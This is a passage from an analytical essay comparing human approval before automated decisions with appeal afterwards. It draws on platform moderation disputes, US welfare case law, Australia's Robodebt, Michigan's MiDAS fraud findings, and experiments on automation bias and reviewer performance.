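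The centre's report also includes some of the platforms' objections. In some cases they say they can't find the content. In others they argue that an account suspended for repeatedly sharing possible violations falls outside Article 21, which the centre calls incorrect. YouTube maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments. The centre is a party to these disagreements, so its account may be unfair to the platforms. But if a platform can't find the post for which it closed an account, its own staff could hardly have reviewed the decision properly.

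The law gives platforms little reason to cooperate. A platform that withholds the file loses by default, but it can ignore a default decision as easily as any other. If it sends the file, the centre may publish another finding against it.

### From one restored post to a changed system

A platform that upholds the painter's complaint has to restore her post. Article 20 doesn't require it to retrain the classifier or to look for other paintings the classifier has removed. The platform can use reversals as training examples, since each one identifies a post the classifier got wrong. But these examples come only from people who complained, so the classifier would learn least about mistakes affecting people who rarely complain.

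Other parts of the DSA address the moderation system as a whole. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them, and Article 35 lists following out-of-court decisions as one way to reduce them. The Slovak group digiQ brought hate speech disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about posts, most of them in Slovak, that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. The centre ruled against the platform in 84 percent of the disputes it could review. It doesn't make general observations about policy in its decisions, but it gave the Commission a summary of these disputes for an EU report on the risks of the largest platforms.

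That pattern suggests the filters work poorly in Slovak, though digiQ chose which posts to dispute. Platforms have to publish accuracy figures by language, which could settle the question. But Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported accuracy by country instead, that X covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages, and that Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

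Complaints can succeed without correcting the system that made the decisions. An example from outside the DSA is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review a small number of its moderation decisions worldwide. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its general recommendations don't.

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the post because it matched an image that a human reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank of banned images. The software also removed other people's posts of the cartoon. According to the Oversight Board's decision of September 2022, 215 of these people appealed and 98 percent won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank, so the software could go on removing it.

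Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case reached the Board. It then restored other posts that the software had removed because of the same match, which is full system correction. If anyone had counted successful appeals by image, the first ten would have been enough to reveal the mistake. The Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess banked images when people often win appeals against their removal.

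A human decision beforehand would not have helped here, because a human had made the original mistake and the software only repeated it. The mistake was easy to correct, since Meta only had to delete one entry. Changing a classifier is harder, because engineers have to retrain it or adjust when it acts, and a change that stops it from removing paintings may also let through photographs that break the rules.

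The Board's work has also led to a change of that kind. In 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because the photographs showed nipples. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway in January 2021 and recommended that Meta improve its detection of text in images so that the software would recognise posts about breast cancer.

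Meta made improvements, and the Board later reported that because of them, human reviewers decided whether to remove 2,500 more posts in 30 days in early 2023. The software would otherwise have removed those posts.

The Board can press for such changes because it asks why a mistake happened, but it takes few cases and depends on Meta to make the changes. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal.

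## Welfare benefits: a hearing before payments stop, or an appeal after

A family on welfare may run out of food in less time than Appeals Centre Europe takes to decide a dispute about a post. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court ruled twice on whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's payments. It required one for welfare but not for disability insurance, and US courts still use the test from the disability case.

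Neither case involved software. When Australia and Michigan later automated decisions about benefits, people could still appeal, and many appeals succeeded. But Michigan kept using its faulty system for almost two years, and Australia for more than four.

### Goldberg v. Kelly: the hearing comes first

The US Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) began with 20 New Yorkers who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. The authorities restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, without settling who was right.

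When the New Yorkers sued, officials could stop payments without warning. The city then introduced a new procedure. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility had to discuss them with her, and a supervisor had to agree that the payments should end. The recipient received a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send him a written statement but could not speak to him. If he agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped immediately. She could have a full hearing only after that, and if she won, she received the money she had missed.

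Three people could therefore look at a case before anyone lost a payment, which would satisfy most rules that require a human decision. The Court still found the procedure unconstitutional. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that a person who qualifies for welfare has nothing else to live on while she waits, and that having to look for food and rent money makes it harder for her to fight the decision. New York's rules required a full hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but counsel conceded that officials did not meet these deadlines.

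Under the ruling, the recipient must receive notice with detailed reasons and be able to give her side in person, question witnesses against her and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the evidence at the hearing, and must give reasons.

The Court required an oral hearing because many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves, and because the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could not be trusted to present their side. A file can show that DeJesus refused counselling, but the explanation has to come from him. The courier was in much the same position, because she knew which gate she had stood at.

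The hearing takes place only if the recipient asks for one, so someone who never answers the letter can lose her payments without a hearing. *Goldberg* therefore works like an appeal that keeps payments going until it is decided. The Court noted that a state that keeps paying until the full hearing doesn't need to hold an earlier one.

Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that the ruling would hurt the poor. He argued that if the government can't easily take people off the rolls, it will investigate exhaustively before it puts them on, and new applicants will have nothing to live on in the meantime. He offered no evidence for this prediction, but agencies do have an incentive to process applications slowly, because delay saves money without terminating anyone's payments.

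### Mathews v. Eldridge: payments may stop first

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 because of chronic anxiety and back trouble. In 1972, a state agency reviewed a questionnaire he had filled out and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then told him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the agency ended his benefits. He could have asked it to reconsider and then had a hearing, and he would have received the missed benefits if he won. Instead, he sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped.

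He won in the lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to two. For the majority, Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors that courts must weigh:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

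Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so Powell thought most people who lost them would be better off than those in *Goldberg*. They might have savings or a working spouse, or be able to claim welfare. He also thought a hearing would add little accuracy, because these decisions were based mainly on doctors' written reports and people could answer the agency's reasons before their benefits ended. The cost would be substantial, since almost everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place.

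His argument is weakest on what the person stood to lose. He accepted that more than a year passed between the last payment and a decision after a hearing. A footnote gave the median income of a disabled worker's family in 1965 as $2,836 a year and its median savings as $940, which would replace that income for about four months. Back pay would not have returned the Eldridges' house. Brennan pointed out in his dissent that they had already lost it to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

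The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Their figures differed because they divided by different totals:

| Reversals counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those after a failed reconsideration | Reconsideration decisions that people appealed | 58.6% |
| All reversals | All denials of benefits | 12.2% |
| All except those on reconsideration | All denials of benefits | 3.3% |

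The 3.3 percent figure leaves out people who won on reconsideration, on the grounds that they typically waited only two months. Powell described the 12.2 percent as the overall rate of error, though it covers only decisions that people appealed. Some reversals may have been based on new evidence, since 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. Powell concluded that the rates were relevant but not decisive.

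In *Mathews*, a physician and a trained colleague had assessed Eldridge's case, and a federal examiner had checked their conclusion. The Court decided only that the government did not also have to hold a hearing before stopping his payments. The ruling therefore does not permit the government to let software stop payments without warning.

### Applying the three factors to software

Suppose a US state's software compares benefit records with employers' wage reports and proposes to end rent assistance of $900 a month for 10,000 people. The state could have an employee call each person before the payments stop.

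The personal stake is high, as in *Goldberg*, because the assistance depends on need and back pay can't undo an eviction.

For the second factor, suppose 10 percent of the proposals are wrong. An employee who only checks the match on his screen might catch 50 of the 1,000 mistakes, while one who calls the recipient might catch 600, because she can tell him that she left the job in March. The safeguard is valuable mainly because it brings in information the software didn't have.

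At 20 minutes each, the calls take about 3,300 hours, or $150,000 at $45 an hour. If they also postpone every termination by two weeks, the state pays about $415 extra to each of 9,000 people who aren't entitled to it, or $3.7 million. Together, these costs come to about $6,500 for each wrongful termination avoided, or about $71,000 if only 1 percent of the proposals were wrong.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the error rate, which an agency doesn't know unless it has tested a random sample of the software's proposals. Powell's opinion gives it a good reason to test, because he wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases" should shape the procedure, not rare exceptions. Caseworkers make many different mistakes, but one bad formula in a program can affect every case of a certain kind.

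A court applying the *Mathews* test can consider such a formula when it assesses the risk of error. But any resulting hearing settles only one person's case, and the test's three factors do not include whether the agency learns from the result.

### How Robodebt produced debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the calculation worked. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax records and divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department assumed the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove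 otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded repayment.

Averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can produce a false debt for someone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she receives benefits. She reports all of this correctly. The system divides her A$20,800 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$800 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), it calculates an overpayment of A$350 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The total is A$4,550, which a 10 percent penalty raises to A$5,005, although she owes nothing.

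Irregular earnings were common among people on benefits, partly because the government wanted them to take whatever work they could find. According to Austaxpolicy, lawmakers had amended the social security laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. The law also based benefits on what a person actually earned in a fortnight, so the averages were both inaccurate and the wrong legal measure.

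Before Robodebt, the department used the same tax records more carefully. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes compliance officers who examined a recipient's file, contacted the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, more than 14 times as many as the officers had reviewed for the same period. The predicted savings depended on involving staff as little as possible. A whistleblower reported that employees were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

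The department also shifted the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that recipients often had to find old payslips and bank statements, although the department had the power to demand them itself. Some of the income was five years old. On paper, the procedure resembled the one in *Mathews*, because people received a notice and could respond before the department decided that they owed money, but the agency in Eldridge's case had collected the medical evidence itself.

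If a person didn't arrange to repay the debt within 28 days, the department began deducting money from her current benefits. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds.

An early pilot gave the department a chance to find the problem without waiting for anyone to appeal. Its results implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers went ahead anyway, because they measured success by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved.

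The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably because it includes many who had not yet repaid anything.

### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop it

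People could challenge a debt inside the department and then before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn government decisions. In March 2017, the law professor Terry Carney, who had sat on such tribunals for almost 40 years, ruled that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt. He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

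Other members reached similar conclusions. The inquiry found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, so the department lost on this point 79 percent of the time. But these 545 cases were only about one for every 900 people affected.

The department had to follow each tribunal ruling in the case of the person who had appealed, but unlike a court's interpretation of a statute, the ruling did not oblige it to treat anyone else the same way. It could cancel that person's debt and keep using the same formula to send notices to others.

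The department could also keep the question from going further by not appealing. The tribunal's first-level hearings were private, and their outcomes were unpublished. An appeal to the second level would have produced a public ruling, but a recipient who had already won had no reason to appeal, so the decision was left to the department, which never appealed. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Carney said this was unusual because the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy.

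The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read an important 2017 tribunal ruling that robodebt debts were unenforceable.

The department treated even the most serious warnings as problems with individual cases. Some people it had accused of owing money died by suicide. The inquiry found that each death may have led to an internal review of that person's case, but that none led to a substantive review of the scheme.

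Carney lost his position in September 2017, when the government did not reappoint him. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. He then published an article about the scheme. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted officials to seek outside legal advice. A draft of that advice from August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible, but the officials never had it finalised.

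The government changed the system only after the dispute reached lawyers and judges it could not disregard as easily. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averages, and the Federal Court declared a debt unlawful in a test case brought by a former recipient, Deanna Amato. The Commonwealth Ombudsman records that in May 2020 the government promised to refund repayments on every debt based even partly on averaging. This promise extended the correction to the whole system, since it included people who had never appealed.

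### The settlements

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation.

Class members received their payments in September 2022. The inquiry then uncovered documents showing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. According to a timeline reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024 so they could bring new claims against those officials. A year later, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

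Refunding the money therefore undid only part of the damage, and the rest of the remedy came ten years after the scheme began. A student who borrowed money or gave up her course to repay a false debt in 2017 would have had to live with the consequences in the meantime.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For almost two years, the software could find that a person had committed fraud without an employee looking at the case.

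If a claimant's information conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally provided false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat her silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly collecting $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest. People who sued the agency alleged that MiDAS also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made with annual income.

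Many of those accused never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS often posted it to an online account they had stopped checking after their benefits ended, and letters went to old addresses. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund. By then, the 30-day appeal period had usually passed.

Protesting in time did not always prevent a seizure. Grant Bauserman told the agency it had made a mistake, but it seized his tax refunds in 2015 before withdrawing the accusation.

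The agency re-examined its findings after a federal lawsuit and pressure from a member of Congress. It first checked 22,427 automated findings and reported in December 2016 that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, had been wrong. A larger review followed in 2017:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

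The review included findings that nobody had contested, and its results imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud.

The lower error rate in cases with human involvement suggests that employees prevented some mistakes, though the agency may have given them different kinds of cases. But nearly half of the findings in those cases were wrong. Thousands of people would probably still have faced false accusations if Michigan had required only that an employee take part in each decision.

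By 2017, the agency had refunded about $21 million. Bauserman and others also sued for damages, and Michigan's highest court allowed their claim in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle it.

### Whether review itself was at fault

Both governments allowed appeals, and these cancelled individual debts. But it took outside lawyers, courts and politicians to make the agencies stop using the faulty methods and reopen other people's cases.

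A defender of human review could reply that other safeguards failed first. In Australia, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Law Society Journal reports that the department repeatedly raised the need for new legislation in early 2015, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the planned use of averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal.

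It also found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. In April 2017, a month after Carney's first ruling, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The tribunal had mostly ruled correctly, but other recipients and their lawyers could not read its decisions. In Michigan, people who had never seen the accusations against them could hardly appeal. According to this argument, review would have worked if officials had been honest and notices had arrived.

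If Cabinet had received honest legal advice in 2015, it might never have approved Robodebt, and published tribunal rulings would have made the scheme harder to defend. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and pausing debt recovery during a dispute. The government accepted its recommendations at least in principle, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions in public services (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

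But the reply does not fully defend review. In 114 decisions, tribunal members accepted averaging as a way to calculate debts without considering the legal rules that might have made it unlawful. People also need review most when officials have ignored good advice, and review gives them little protection if it works only when the department wants to know about its mistakes.

Better notice would have done more to help individuals than to correct the system. If every falsely accused person in Michigan had received a letter and appealed, the agency would have had to hear roughly 44,000 appeals, and each decision would have applied to only one person. The number of appeals might have forced managers to look for a common cause, but an individual right of appeal did not require them to.

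The cartoon that Facebook kept removing despite successful appeals is useful evidence here, because it involved neither hidden legal advice nor missing notices.

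## What experiments show about people who approve or review automated decisions

It is unclear from Michigan's records how much its employees improved on the software's fraud findings. Both a human-decision rule and a human-review rule depend on someone who can tell a wrong output from a right one. Experiments can measure how often people do this, because researchers know the right answer to each case and can choose at random who sees the software's output.

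### How often people accept wrong advice

Some early research on automation bias came from aviation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people in a flight study followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first did this without software, then again two weeks later with a software estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

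In about 39 of 560 assisted judgments (7 percent), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the software's wrong estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. The rate must be higher among cases where the software was wrong, because the 560 also include all the cases where it was right. However, no group judged the images twice without software, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway. Overall, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the software than without it.

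The final answers were close to an average of the expert's first estimate and the software's. If *I* is the first estimate, *A* the advice and *w* the weight a person gives to the advice, the final answer is *F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*. Suppose the true share is 30 percent, an expert first answers 30, and the software shows 10. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.5, her final answer is 20, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. A wrong output can therefore change the result even if the person only half trusts it. Averaging is still often sensible, since two independent estimates are usually better than one.

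Checking a finished answer is closer to what an employee does when he approves a proposal or hears an appeal. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. (The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes.) Each participant saw ten tables with a proposed figure and marked it correct or incorrect. How well they did depended heavily on the kind of problem:

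| Proposed figure | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented | 82% |
| From the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong under the task's definitions | 31% |
| Correct, but only under an unfamiliar accounting rule | 21% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of mistake by comparing numbers. To catch the third, they had to apply the rules printed at the bottom of every screen. The courier's misplaced map pin would be harder still to catch, because the distance in her file matches the location data exactly and no rule in the file is broken.

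Beck and colleagues also made half the participants type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group accepted more wrong figures than the others, apparently to save effort. It also rejected fewer correct ones, so its accuracy was about the same (68 percent against 66). In many workplaces, rejecting similarly takes more work than approving. The Pentagon's drone memo, for example, requires a signed explanation only from people who reject a request. Requiring reasons for either decision would remove this incentive to agree.

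Paid online participants may care less about the task than professionals do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, while all four that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field. Laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate automation bias among careful specialists, but they may be a better guide to call-centre employees who have no particular knowledge of the cases they approve.

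### Rejecting advice that was right

A reviewer can also introduce errors by overruling a system that was right. In the emissions experiment, 79 percent of participants rejected the correct figure that depended on an unfamiliar accounting rule. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the system is wrong. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 43 percent. The participants did much better. But suppose a platform's model flags 100 accounts for closure and is wrong about only 10. An employee who stops seven of the wrong closures but also rejects 20 percent of the 90 correct ones adds 18 mistakes to the three that remain, so 21 decisions are wrong instead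 of 10.

That may still be the better outcome. Three innocent couriers lose their income instead of ten, while 18 who stole dinners keep working. A lawmaker who thinks a wrongful closure is much worse than a missed theft should accept this exchange, even though it lowers the overall accuracy of the decisions.

Professionals also disregard good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants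 had done.

Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the AI. But even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. As a result, participants with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

### Whether overseers reduce discrimination

The same experiment tested whether a human would stop a discriminatory system. The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

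Participants who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

This result is worrying because the researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each applicant's gender had raised or lowered the rating. A bank employee who sees only a total score is less likely to notice the problem.

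The humans did not necessarily add to the AI's discrimination. They followed the generic AI only loosely, so they probably weakened its preference for men. They also reduced the benefit of the fair AI by following it inconsistently. The paper concludes that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but it also finds that those preferences had about the same influence with or without an AI.

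The stakes were a few euros, and nobody met the applicants, so real recruiters may behave differently. In later interviews, 13 of the participants said they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness, a pressure that the experiment did not include. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely found out whether their decisions had been right.

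Older evidence supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. Even if a new system improves decisions at first, a short trial may not show what its users will do a few years later.

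### Time pressure and caseload

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. The limit did not make the experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did switch, their estimates ended up further from the truth. The software's estimate also had more influence overall under the time limit. Experts with more years in the field relied less on the software's estimate.

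The results of the emissions experiment are less clear. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and caught more mistakes, but they also rejected more correct figures. Because participants chose their own pace, this does not prove that giving a hurried person more time would help.

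Neither study came close to the pace reported from some real systems, such as 20 seconds per target in Gaza or 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna. The studies also didn't last for months, so they can't show how employees perform after reviewing hundreds of files a week for that long. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, observes that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Hindi 2025; *Green*).

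In everyday use, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, approved 97 percent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier company figure of 93 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

### Loss of skill

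A reviewer who can catch a system's mistakes may become worse at it after relying on the system for a while. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

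The researchers did not assign anyone to AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths without losing any skill.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

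| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

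Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. An employee who approves a model's proposals every day is in the Polish doctors' position, because the model stays in use. Still, looking for growths on a moving image is very different from reading a file, so we can't infer much from either study about how quickly a caseworker's skills would fade.

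### Judging before, with or after the output

The order in which people see information affects how much software influences them. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with online shopping. Participants read customer reviews of a product and an AI summary, in either order, and then rated the product. The summary influenced their ratings more when they saw it first. Order did not change how much the customer reviews influenced them.

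*Bias by Necessity* (2026) found a similar effect in about 290 people who had to estimate a number after seeing another number, called an anchor. Their estimates covered on average 51 percent of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the background information, and 68 percent when it came afterwards. The paper reports a standardised effect of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8. Either value is a moderate to large effect, but the anchors were not AI advice.

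These results support letting an employee read the file and record his own view before he sees the model's recommendation. They aren't a reason to choose a human-decision rule over a human-review rule, or the reverse, because neither requires this order. Under a human-decision rule, a platform can still put the recommendation at the top of the file its employee reads before deciding whether to close an account. Under a human-review rule, it can hide the model's score from whoever hears the appeal, although that person will usually know that the account is closed.

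No published experiment appears to directly compare human decisions made before the act with human review on appeal. Researchers could do so by giving the same 200 files to two groups of trained employees. One group would decide whether to close each account, and the other would hear an appeal against a closure that had already taken effect. Only half of the appeals would include a statement from the courier, so the researchers could separate the effect of timing from the effect of new evidence.

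It is hard to predict whether approval in advance or review on appeal works better. People who hear appeals may hesitate to undo what their company has done, and they usually learn the outcome before they read the evidence. But they also hear from someone who thinks the decision is wrong and may know why, while an employee who approves closures in advance often has only the file and the recommendation.

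Records of real appeals suggest how much work a reversal takes, though they can't replace such an experiment. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an e-commerce company, 19 of which succeeded. The successful appeals took more investigation, averaging about five steps each. That may be because complicated cases are more likely to contain a mistake, or because employees need more evidence to reverse a decision than to confirm it. Either way, a company that measures its reviewers by the number of appeals they close gives them a reason to confirm decisions.

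### Green's argument and the replies

Green made the best-known case against relying on human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 40 of these policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms as required, but he argued that the evidence suggests people can't.

Green also argues that if the overseer can't correct the algorithm, the policy leaves it as faulty as before but makes it easier for an agency to adopt, because officials can promise that a human remains in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the caseworker who approved the result. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the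 plan.

The experiments only partly support his first point. People miss many mistakes, especially those that take knowledge or judgment to spot, but participants in the emissions study caught about four in five of the simpler ones. "Unable" is therefore too strong in general, though it fits better when an employee has only a few seconds, no independent evidence and a manager who wants him to agree.

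The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it concerns how governments behave. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that simply having human oversight may not make a system seem fairer to people. But Green's argument requires only that oversight reassure ministers, courts or purchasing departments, not the people affected. Cigna could use its doctors' signatures in this way whether or not any patient found them convincing.

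One reply is that oversight sometimes works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. They want the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. But participants in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

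Another set of replies is that overseers can be improved, but there is little evidence that training does this. Participants in the emissions study completed a tutorial with examples, and the time they spent on its instructions had almost no relation to their accuracy. The finding that more experienced pathologists relied less on automation is more encouraging, but an employer can't provide years of professional practice in a short course.

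Explanations have a mixed record. The recruiters and bankers could see how the generic AI had rated gender, but the AI still influenced them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), however, reports better results from explanations about fairness in an experiment on parole decisions. An explanation probably helps most when it makes a mistake easy to check. If the explanation is "Refused because of three missed payments", an employee can look up the payments, while a list of weights may only make the system look thorough.

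There is better evidence for making people think before they see the system's recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) discusses designs that do this, called cognitive forcing functions. An interface might make someone commit to an answer first, or wait before the recommendation appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. An employer whose staff dislike the extra step may soon remove it, particularly if it slows them down.

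A broader reply is that the job is more at fault than the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats the overseer's interface and working conditions as things an employer can improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. If so, a law that requires "human oversight" but addresses none of these leaves the outcome largely to the employer.

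A bank can test whether its own arrangement works by planting files with known mistakes in its employees' queue. If they catch 60 out of 100, their true catch rate for similar mistakes is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The files would have to include difficult mistakes as well as typing errors, because otherwise the test would show only whether employees can spot mismatched numbers.

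## How the two forms compare when decisions number in the millions

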